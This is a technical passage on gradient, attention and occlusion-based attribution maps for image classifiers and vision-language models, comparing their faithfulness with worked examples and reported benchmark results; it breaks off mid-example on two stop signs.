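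A network can have gradients like these when what a pattern indicates depends on where it appears. For a classifier that recognises beaches, a sandy texture might be evidence for a beach at the bottom of the picture and against one at the top. Averaging the gradients keeps the texture's overall effect but loses how that effect varies by position, so Grad-CAM can only strengthen, weaken or invert a feature map as a whole.

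In networks with global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, so averaging it loses no information. Draelos and Carin proved that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map for these networks, among which they list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) extends the result to pooled networks with a slightly more complicated final step. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produced different maps on a vision transformer, a network that processes image patches with attention, when its output came from a single summary token instead of an average over patches.

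The values of a HiResCAM map are guaranteed to add up to the score, apart from a constant, if the network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, where every location can have its own weight. Draelos and Carin offer no such guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers.

To see how much the difference matters in practice, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. They then showed people 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet. For most classes, people more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped better with hand-drawn object masks, with a mean IoU of 31.8 percent against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. HiResCAM is provably more faithful for these networks, so ranking the two methods by overlap would have favoured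 the less faithful one.

### Small objects and saturated scores

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different problem with the average. If a picture contains several objects of the same class, different feature maps may respond to each, and maps that respond at fewer locations get smaller weights. In the paper's example, three feature maps respond at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 locations, with a gradient of 1 wherever they respond. Grad-CAM gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object appears less than a seventh as bright as the largest.

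Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive gradients and gives each location its own coefficient $a^{kc}_{ij}$:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

With suitable coefficients, the three objects in the example become equally bright. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the coefficients from higher derivatives of the score, but *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) identifies weak points in that derivation and reports that Grad-CAM++ is approximately the same as setting negative gradients to zero and taking the ordinary average. In the 2-by-2 example, this simpler version gives weights of 0.75 and 0, and raises the misleading value at the top left from 2 to 3. Grad-CAM++ still applies one weight to a whole feature map, so it does not solve the problem that HiResCAM addresses.

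All the gradient-based methods so far share another limitation. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a score may stop responding to small changes once the evidence is strong, which is called saturation. If a network has already detected ample evidence of a strawberry, slightly more red may have no effect, although removing the berry would change the output completely.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ to show how a gradient can miss an important input. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method based on that gradient assigns the input no importance, even though changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

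Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for missing evidence, usually a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way. For a model $F$, the attribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

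The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and always gets an attribution of zero, so a black cat may seem to have contributed little to the answer "cat". Integrated gradients also takes longer than Grad-CAM, because it needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per image instead of one.

### Testing maps on randomised networks

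Heat maps that look convincing may contain little information about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing this by destroying what a network has learned and checking whether its maps change. They carried out three kinds of randomisation:

- **Cascading:** They replaced the weights with random values one layer or block at a time, beginning at the output and continuing until the whole network was random.
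- **Single layers:** They randomised one layer and left all the others intact.
- **Labels:** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The networks included Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing.

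Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each step back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the network was entirely random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail, failed too. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained network.

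After several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions had almost no correlation with the original ones. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself, so a viewer who ignores the signs could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended somewhat on which similarity measure Adebayo and colleagues used. Measured by structural similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

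### Why passing is not enough

The randomisation tests can rule a method out, and Adebayo and colleagues present them for that purpose. A map that does not depend on the network's weights cannot explain what the network learned. Even a map that passes these tests can mark the wrong places.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this with a network that could not use part of the image. In a version of VGG-16, they permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom 9 of 14 rows of the final feature maps to the rest of the network. Because the remaining rows draw on a wide area of the image, only the bottom 24 percent of the image had no influence on the output. The network still reached 87 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

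Grad-CAM nevertheless marked areas inside the strip because it averages gradients, as described above. It computes a feature map's weight from the rows that matter and then applies that weight to all 14 rows. Most of the related methods that Taimeskhanov and colleagues examined also use one weight per feature map. HiResCAM is the exception. It multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at that position, so the result is zero in the disconnected rows, where the gradient is zero.

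A method can also do better on the tests just by producing noisier maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that random noise does very well when the test uses structural similarity, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost nothing in common.

A faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same when a network's later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, randomising the later layers can't make the output depend on the lake. Binder and colleagues also found that a ResNet's scores before and after they randomised one layer were correlated, because ResNets contain connections that bypass individual layers. A network that has changed only slightly should have a similar explanation.

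These problems may account for a disagreement between tests. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation tests, but it did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome of the randomisation tests also depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

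### How Grad-CAM performs on ordinary classifiers

The evidence for Grad-CAM comes from experiments that changed the image or the training data and compared the effect with the map. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch at a time in 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated the changes with Grad-CAM's values. The rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

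Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to find a fault in a classifier they had trained on image-search pictures to distinguish doctors from nurses. Its accuracy on new pictures was 82 percent. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier was mislabelling female doctors and male nurses. In the training pictures, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added more pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90 percent on a more balanced test set. Sorting the errors by gender would have revealed the same bias, but the maps gave them a reason to check for it.

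Planting a clue in the training pictures allows a stricter test, because the experimenter knows what the network has learned to use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained on pictures in which a small marker identified one class. When the marker was present, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on it in 100 percent of test images. When it was absent, the peak still fell on the same spot 92 percent of the time. The textbook treats this as a strength, since the map reveals the shortcut even in pictures without the marker. The network's output may have depended on whether the marker was at that spot. But a user who saw only an unmarked picture and its map would probably look for an object there and find none.

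*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) reports one of the clearest recent results in Grad-CAM's favour. Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.4 percent accuracy. For 200 test images, they replaced pixels with a blurred version of the picture, starting with those that Grad-CAM scored highest, and plotted the probability of the predicted sign as they replaced more pixels. A smaller area under this curve means that the probability fell sooner. The area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for a random order.

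Ahmed and Syfullah also ran the test in reverse, starting from the blurred picture and restoring the highest-scored pixels first. A larger area is better in this version, and Grad-CAM reached 0.888, compared with 0.605 for random order. When they randomised the last layers, the maps no longer resembled the hand.

The highlighted region clearly mattered to this network. However, random order is a weak baseline because it spreads the damage over the whole picture, while a map concentrates it on one area. A plain mask of the hand might also beat random order by a wide margin. The maps are coarse too. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too large to separate neighbouring fingers, and some signs differ only in the position of one finger.

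Grad-CAM's advantage was smaller in two similar studies. For *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a network that identifies trees from their bark, the area under the deletion curve was 0.298 for Grad-CAM and 0.342 for random order. For *AgroVisNet* (2026), which recognises plant diseases, restoring pixels in the order of the Grad-CAM or Grad-CAM++ map gave an area of about 0.93, against 0.90 for random order. Bark has a similar texture all over the trunk, and signs of disease can cover a whole leaf. When evidence is this widespread, almost any set of pixels contains some of it, so even a perfectly faithful map could do only slightly better than random order.

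The quality of a Grad-CAM map also depends on the type of network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) reports tests of Grad-CAM on 90 versions of three classifiers, with accuracies from 10 to 80 percent. On one measure of faithfulness, more accurate versions did not consistently have better maps. Maps from ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt were more faithful than maps from VGG16. VGG16 ends in several fully connected layers, where averaging the gradients can lose information, while ResNet-50 uses global average pooling. This difference may explain part of the gap, but CRAFT, another explanation method tested, also did better on the two newer networks.

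## Extending gradient maps to generated answers

A classifier has one score for each label, so a researcher only has to choose a label to apply Grad-CAM. A vision-language model produces a new set of logits for each token it generates, and an answer can run to hundreds of tokens. The map for a generated answer therefore depends on which score the researcher differentiates, which layer they use, and how they project the image tokens' scores back onto the image.

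### Which score to differentiate

The simplest quantity to differentiate is the logit of one answer token. Suppose a model is asked about a photograph of a strawberry recoloured blue, and it answers "The strawberry is blue". The researcher gives the model the picture, the question and the words "The strawberry is", then differentiates the logit for "blue" as the next token. The researcher keeps the earlier words fixed because a different sentence might have no colour word at that position.

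This logit does not show why the model chose "blue" over another colour. As an illustration, suppose that each part of the picture adds a fixed amount to two logits:

| Part of the picture | "blue" | "red" | "blue" minus "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue skin | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Leaves and seeds | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Bowl | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The leaves and seeds identify the object in the question, which makes any colour word more likely, but they favour "red" because most strawberries are red. A map of the logit for "blue" marks all three parts as evidence. A map of the difference marks only the skin and counts the leaves and seeds against "blue". Both maps are correct. The logit map shows what raised the score of "blue", while the difference map shows what made the model prefer "blue" to "red". The formula for turning logits into probabilities gives

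$$\log\frac{p(\text{blue})}{p(\text{red})} = z_{\text{blue}} - z_{\text{red}}$$

so the bowl, which raises both logits equally, has no effect on the choice between the two words. In a knowledge conflict the difference is usually more informative, because it compares the image's answer with the memorised one. However, the researcher has to name the competing word, and "blue" minus "purple" could give another map. With Grad-CAM, the subtraction also has to come before the step that sets negative values to zero. Subtracting two finished maps would give the skin a value of 3 instead of 4, because its −1 for "red" would already have become 0.

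Maps for related words also overlap for a geometric reason. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied models such as CLIP, which represent a word as a vector and compare it with the image. Let the vectors for words A and B have length 1 and an angle θ between them. If the map V depends linearly on the word's vector, then

$$V_B = \cos\theta \; V_A + V_{B\perp A}$$

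where the last term is the map for the part of B that is unrelated to A. A map for "cat" can therefore highlight a dog in a picture without a cat. For the names of 1,000 ImageNet classes, the cosine averaged 0.59 and was never zero. In a generative model, the output weights for each word play a similar role to these vectors, so the maps for "blue" and "red" probably share a component too.

The log-probability of "blue" avoids the need to name a competitor. Its gradient is

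$$\nabla \log p(\text{blue}) = \nabla z_{\text{blue}} - \sum_w p(w)\,\nabla z_w$$

which compares "blue" with a weighted average of all words. If "red" is the only serious alternative, the result is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by p(red).

Log-probabilities also add up across tokens, so a researcher can explain a whole passage at once. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) mask a region of the image and define its effect on a passage as the sum of the drops in the log-probabilities of the passage's tokens. If the text is held fixed, this sum equals the drop in the log-probability of the whole passage. But the sum mixes the evidence for different words, such as "strawberry" and "blue".

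The choice of which words to map matters more for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains "the berry looks blue", the model can take its final "blue" from that sentence. A map for the final word alone might then highlight almost nothing in the picture, even though the picture determined the earlier "blue".

### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM needs a layer whose values still correspond to positions in the image. The vision encoder has such layers, and a gradient taken there accounts for all later processing of the image features because it passes back through the whole language model. But gradients become noisy over so many layers, and *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) describes the resulting maps as fragmented and often unfaithful. In DeepStack models, a gradient taken only at the language model's input also misses the image features that enter at deeper layers.

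The alternative is to use the image tokens inside the language model. The gradient at each layer measures only how much those tokens influence the answer from that layer onwards. By the later layers, the relevant image information may already have passed to the question and answer tokens. After the last layer, the image tokens' influence is exactly zero, because the model computes the answer's logit from the final state of the last token in the sequence. A Grad-CAM map computed from the image tokens' final states would therefore be blank.

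Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, instead multiply each image token's final state by the output weights for a word, which gives a score as if the model were about to generate a word at that position. They note that Grad-CAM and CAM are then identical, since the gradient of this score is the output weights. The method, often called a logit lens, shows which image tokens contain something that resembles "blue", but not which of them the answer drew on, so it is closer to evidence about processing than about dependence.

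### From image tokens back to pixels

In LLaVA-1.5, converting a map to pixels is fairly simple because one grid of tokens covers the whole image. Interpolation makes the enlarged map look smooth but adds no detail. If a model merges two-by-two blocks of 14-pixel patches, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, and it is impossible to tell from the token scores which of the four patches mattered.

When a model splits an image into tiles and adds a thumbnail, combining their scores into one map requires choosing how to spread each token's score over the original pixels. Suppose the model cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into four tiles of 448 by 448 and adds a thumbnail of the same size as a tile. With 28-pixel tokens, a tile token covers 28 by 28 pixels of the original, while a thumbnail token covers 56 by 56. Copying each token's score to all its pixels preserves the score's strength, but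 a thumbnail token then affects four times as many pixels as a tile token with the same score. Dividing the score among the pixels preserves the total but makes the thumbnail's evidence look four times fainter. Drawing separate maps for the tiles and the thumbnail avoids this choice and also shows which view supplied the evidence.

Kang, Han and colleagues score image regions instead of individual tokens. They group image tokens into regions, usually 16 to 128 per picture, using features from DINOv3, a separate vision model. A region such as "the red car" is easier to interpret than one token, and masking a few dozen regions takes less time than masking hundreds of tokens. To show finer detail, the researchers distribute each region's score over its patches according to DINOv3's attention, so the detail inside a region is not evidence about the vision-language model.

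### Mixed tokens and attention sinks

All these conversions assume that a token at the strawberry's position represents the strawberry. Attention weakens that link because it mixes the tokens in every layer. Suppose a token keeps 90 percent of its own content in each layer and takes 10 percent from other tokens. After 24 layers, 0.9²⁴, or about 8 percent, of its content is original, ignoring anything that returns from other tokens. Real models do not mix at a fixed rate, but a high score at one position can still reflect evidence from another.

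Attention weights themselves seem to offer a simple map, since they determine how much each word takes in from each image token. However, some image tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the word is. These are called attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found them at the same places in a picture for words as different as "knife" and "cup", mostly in the background. The sinks have extremely large values in a few dimensions of their internal state. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, which are also very large in the marker that opens every text. Kang, Kim and colleagues classify a token as a sink if

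$$\max_{d \,\in\, \text{sink dimensions}} \frac{|x_d|}{\text{RMS}(x)} \ge 20$$

where x is the token's internal state and RMS is the root mean square of its values.

They then blocked attention from the text to the sinks, which hardly changed the model's performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially. Sinks matter little because a token's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by the vector it passes on, and this product is small for sinks. Attention weights always add up to 1, so sinks may hold attention that is not needed elsewhere.

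*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) describes some sinks as important. These start in the vision encoder as tokens with unusually large vectors, and then attract attention in the language model. That attention is part of the evidence for their importance, but the blocking test casts doubt on attention as a measure of importance. The test may not have covered these sinks, however, because their large values are in different dimensions from those of sinks that arise in the language model. If such a token summarises the whole picture, it could matter to the answer even though its position doesn't show where the evidence is.

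Attention weights still contain useful information when a method uses them selectively. Kang, Han and colleagues trained a linear formula that takes the weights from all attention heads, the units that work in parallel in each layer, and predicts the effect of masking a region. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the formula scored 0.72 on their measure of how well a map predicts these effects, compared with 0.40 for a plain average over heads and 0.31 for random values.

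### Propagating relevance through attention

Gradients offer another way to select among heads. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined attention weights with gradients and followed them through the layers. Their method needs the attention matrix A of every head, in which row i and column j show how much token i takes from token j, and the gradient of one output score y with respect to each matrix. For each layer, it multiplies the two, discards negative values and averages over heads:

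$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \odot A\Big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of one matrix is multiplied by the matching entry of the other. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity matrix, since at first each token contains only itself, and each layer updates it:

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Suppose the question word "strawberry" attends to an image patch showing a berry with a weighted value of 0.4 in one layer. In the next layer, the answer position attends to that word with a value of 0.5 and to the patch itself with 0.1. The patch's relevance to the answer is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, of which 0.2 comes through the word. A map of the last layer's attention would show only the direct 0.1.

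Chefer and colleagues also gave rules for models that process text and image in separate streams. They tested VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models that choose an answer from a fixed list, on 10,000 questions from the VQA dataset. Removing more than 80 percent of LXMERT's image tokens, starting with the least relevant, changed its accuracy little. Accuracy stayed above zero even with every image token removed, because the models could answer some questions from the text alone.

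On ViT-Base, an image classifier built from attention layers, they removed tokens in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The area was 17.3 for their method and 34.1 for a version of Grad-CAM applied to the last attention layer. These models have far fewer layers than current vision-language models, and each output was a single label.

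### Combining the words of a response

GLIMPSE extends this propagation to a whole generated response. It uses the attention matrices, the gradient of each generated token's logit, and each token's probability. In every layer, heads whose attention coincides with positive gradients get more weight. Each layer's own weight then depends on the size of its gradients and on its depth, with later layers favoured. This gives one map $R_t$ for each generated token t, and the final map is a weighted average:

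$$\tilde{R} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ is its average relevance to the words of the question. In one example, the model listed foods on a table and wrongly included noodles. The word "noodles" had a low probability, so it had little influence on the combined map. To find where the mistake came from, a researcher would therefore need the map for that word rather than the combined map.

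Shen tested GLIMPSE with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on VQA-HAT, a dataset of heat maps that people produced for questions about pictures. The rank correlation with the human maps was 0.250 for GLIMPSE and 0.020 for Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues' method scored −0.153 using all layers and 0.171 using only the last 12, which suggests that noise from early layers builds up in deep models. Without its weighting toward later layers, GLIMPSE's correlation dropped to −0.167. Shen reports results for the settings that scored best, so the correlation on new data may be somewhat lower.

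Agreement with people tests plausibility. To test faithfulness, Shen removed the highest-scored patches and measured how fast the model's confidence in its original response fell. Over the first 30 percent of patches, the area under the curve was 0.589 for the human heat maps, 0.617 for GLIMPSE and 0.782 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). People without access to the model therefore identified influential patches slightly better than GLIMPSE did. In ordinary photographs, the evidence is usually where people expect it, so a map may score well on this test even if its maker knows little about the model.

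### Removing the influence of earlier words

The Token Activation Map deals with a problem that GLIMPSE leaves in place. In a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" often lights up the plate as well. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to interference from earlier words and subtract it. They use the final states of the image tokens, collected in a matrix F, and the output weights $w_t$ for the word to be explained:

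$$A_t = \text{ReLU}(F w_t), \qquad \tilde{A}_t = \text{ReLU}\Big(\text{filter}\Big(A_t - s\sum_{k<t} r_k A_k\Big)\Big)$$

The weights $r_k$ add up to 1 and are larger for earlier words more closely related to the current one. A repeated word gets a weight of zero so it does not erase its own map. The factor $s$ makes the subtracted map fit the original as closely as possible, and the filter smooths out isolated bright tokens.

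With Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO Caption, the method scored 39.1 on F1-IoU, compared with 30.1 for Grad-CAM. F1-IoU combines the overlap between nouns' maps and hand-drawn object masks with the share of the picture that stays dark for function words such as "the". The overlap alone rose from 21.2 percent with Grad-CAM to 27.4 percent with the method. F1-IoU also counts pronouns as function words, so a dark map for "her" raises the score, even though a model would normally need the picture to choose between "her" and "his".

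Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility. They argue that removing parts of an image changes the generated text, which leaves no fixed word to score. Other researchers have since solved that problem by holding the text fixed. A more serious concern is that the subtraction may remove real evidence, which the plausibility score cannot detect. If the model expected a fork because it recognised a plate, the plate is evidence for "fork", and removing it from the map makes the map more plausible but less faithful. Li, Wang and colleagues call their approach causal, but it never changes the image. As a check, they replaced a word's map with the map of a random earlier word, and the overlap with the object masks fell to 6.2 percent. This shows that the maps are specific to each word, but not that the model used the marked regions.

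### Averaging over several token grids

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, tested a similar subtraction with the text held fixed. Their method, ERCR, also reduces the fragmentation caused by the grid of image tokens. If a strawberry lies across the borders of several tokens, its evidence can end up in some of them and not others, which breaks up the map. ERCR makes copies of the picture at 50 and 75 percent of its size, so the borders fall in different places. It computes a map for the same word on the original and both copies, converts all three to the original coordinates and averages them, which makes fragments that appear on only one grid fainter.

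ERCR then subtracts a map of the earlier words, but weights them in the opposite way to the Token Activation Map. It compares the 50 most likely tokens at each earlier position with those at the current one, and gives more weight to positions whose lists overlap less. Liang, Huang and colleagues reason that the maps of unrelated words are less likely to contain evidence for the current word. If so, ERCR should be less likely to remove the plate from the map for "fork".

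On COCO Caption with Qwen2-VL-2B, ERCR raised the F1-IoU from 39.1 to 44.5. Most of the gain came from darker maps for function words, while the overlap with object masks rose only from 27.4 to 29.4 percent. For words made of several tokens, averaging the tokens' results gave almost the same score (43.8) as using only the first token (44.2).

The deletion test is more informative about faithfulness. Liang, Huang and colleagues kept the caption fixed, removed the 30 percent of pixels with the highest scores, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the object's name:

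| Model | CAM | Token Activation Map | ERCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.96 | 2.18 | 2.40 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 0.44 | 1.79 | 2.20 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.48 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.68 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

A drop of 2.4 means that the word's probability fell to about one eleventh of its original value. Both methods did better than plain CAM on every model, so on average the subtraction and smoothing did not remove the evidence that mattered. The results also show that a logit lens can find regions the answer depends on, even though it is applied to the image tokens and not the answer. The test covered only object names with available masks, and for these the evidence is usually the object itself. The test is less informative about words such as "blue" or "left".

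### Following evidence through written reasoning

None of these methods was designed for an answer that follows a long passage of reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the evidence is an officer's cap. The model used the cap to write words such as "wearing" and "badge", and those words then contributed to the answer. The cap ranked only 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence on the answer. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

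Their method, VTRACE, computes that sum. It runs the model once over the image, the question and the finished response, and reads the attention weights and the vectors that tokens pass to one another. From these it fills a matrix W, in which $W_{ij}$ measures how far token i pushed a later token j in the direction in which j changed. Before this comparison, VTRACE subtracts the average vector of all image tokens from each image token, and does the same for text, so that only what distinguishes a token counts. With W scaled so that its largest entry is about 1, the total influence over all paths is

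$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where γ sets how much longer paths count. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a token can influence only later ones. For a simple case with γ = 1, suppose the cap's direct influence on the answer is 0.01. It also influences "wearing" by 0.3 and "badge" by 0.2, and these words influence the answer by 0.4 and 0.5. The total is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.23, almost all of it indirect.

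VTRACE can explain a single word, a passage or the full response, and it ranks image and question tokens in one list. To make their scores comparable, it masks the image, then the question, then both, and uses the resulting drops in the response's probability to calculate the image's share of the total score.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues tested VTRACE with Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks, including MathVista and MMMU. They removed the highest-ranked image and question tokens and measured the probability of the original response. The area under the resulting probability curve was on average 18.0 percent smaller than for the strongest of seven other methods. When they ranked only image tokens, the improvement was 9.3 percent. The indirect paths contributed most to the result. Without them, the area fell from 0.610 to 0.470 in the reverse test, which restores the highest-ranked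 tokens first. The seven methods did not include GLIMPSE, the Token Activation Map or ERCR, so the results do not show which of these is the most faithful.

Multiplying influences along a path also assumes that the same information is passed along at every step. The cap might have led the model to write "wearing", and "wearing" might have affected the answer only through grammar. VTRACE would still assign the cap the product of these two influences, as would Chefer and colleagues' method.

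### Access and cost

All five methods need a model whose weights and internal states the researcher can access:

| Method | What it reads | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' propagation | Attention weights and their gradients | One backward pass per score |
| GLIMPSE | The same, plus token probabilities | One backward pass per generated token |
| Token Activation Map | Final token states and output weights | No backward pass |
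| ERCR | The same | Two more runs, on the resized pictures |
| VTRACE | Attention weights and the vectors tokens pass on | One run over the response and three with masked input |

Even with open weights, a model's software may need changes. Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, do not return the attention weights, so Li, Wang and colleagues had to rewrite the attention code to test attention-based maps.

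Backward passes become slow when the reasoning is long. Kang, Han and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds per 10 generated tokens for a simple gradient map on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. At that rate, a 2,000-token response takes more than nine minutes, and the time per token rises with length. VTRACE typically took 0.26 seconds to explain every token of a response, because it builds its matrix once and reuses it.

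*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the strongest models are available only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an output. Researchers have to change the picture and query these models again.

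## Removing parts of the image and asking again

Covering part of an image and asking the question again is a more direct way than a gradient to measure how much the answer depends on that part. It works on both open and closed models, and researchers use it to make attribution maps and to test maps from other methods.

### Covering one area at a time

The simplest version is the occlusion map, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to find out whether a classifier recognised an object or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of an area is the drop in probability when the square covers it:

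$$o_i = p(\text{full picture}) - p(\text{picture without area } i)$$

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered the wheel. A strong internal response to a region therefore did not mean the output depended most on that region.

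The size of the square affects the result. A small square may leave enough of an object visible for the model to recognise it, while a large one also covers whatever is beside the object. The number of model runs is another constraint. Moving a 64 by 64 pixel square across a 224 by 224 pixel picture in steps of 8 pixels takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs.

### Covering many areas at random

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered many areas at once. To make a mask, RISE keeps or removes each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with equal probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and shifts it by a random distance. It then runs the model on thousands of masked copies of the picture. The score of pixel λ is

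$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

where $f$ is the probability of the chosen output, $N$ is the number of masks, and $M_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps the pixel and 0 if it removes it, with values in between at the soft edges. Dividing by the average mask value $\mathbb{E}[M]$ makes the score roughly the mean prediction over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the average over all masks instead of zero, and only differences within a map are meaningful.

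In one example, a ResNet-50 classifier gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" marked the only black sheep. The method also works for captions if the researcher holds the earlier words fixed and uses the probability of the next word as $f$. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per map for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. At one second per run, a vision-language model would take more than two hours to process 8,000 masks.

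### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed the deletion and insertion tests, which work on any attribution map and which Ahmed and Syfullah later used on hand signs. The deletion curve plots the output's probability as the highest-scored pixels disappear, and the insertion curve plots it as they return to a blurred picture. Each curve reduces to one number, the area under the curve (AUC). If $p(q)$ is the probability after a fraction $q$ of the pixels has changed, then

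$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 p(q)\,dq \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(q_{j-1})+p(q_j)}{2}\,(q_j-q_{j-1})$$

Suppose a researcher removes an image's pixels a quarter at a time, starting with those a map ranks highest, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The area under this probability curve is 0.23. If a second map gives 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, the area is 0.54. The first map does better because it ranks the influential pixels higher. A smaller area is better on deletion, while a larger one is better on insertion.

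Both curves in this example end at the same value because no picture is left. In a vision-language model, that value reflects the probability the model gives the answer from the question alone. If the model gives "red" a probability of 0.70 without a picture, even an excellent map will usually have a deletion area of about 0.70 or more. Areas are therefore comparable only between maps for the same question and answer. An average over a benchmark also depends on how many of its answers the model could have given without the picture.

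With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. The figures were 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, and 0.142 and 0.662 for a sliding square. RISE may have done better partly because, like the tests, it measures how the model responds to images with large parts missing.

### Two stop signs

Removing one area at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, like the two strawberries in a bowl. Suppose a model answers the question "Is there a stop sign?" about a street with two stop signs:

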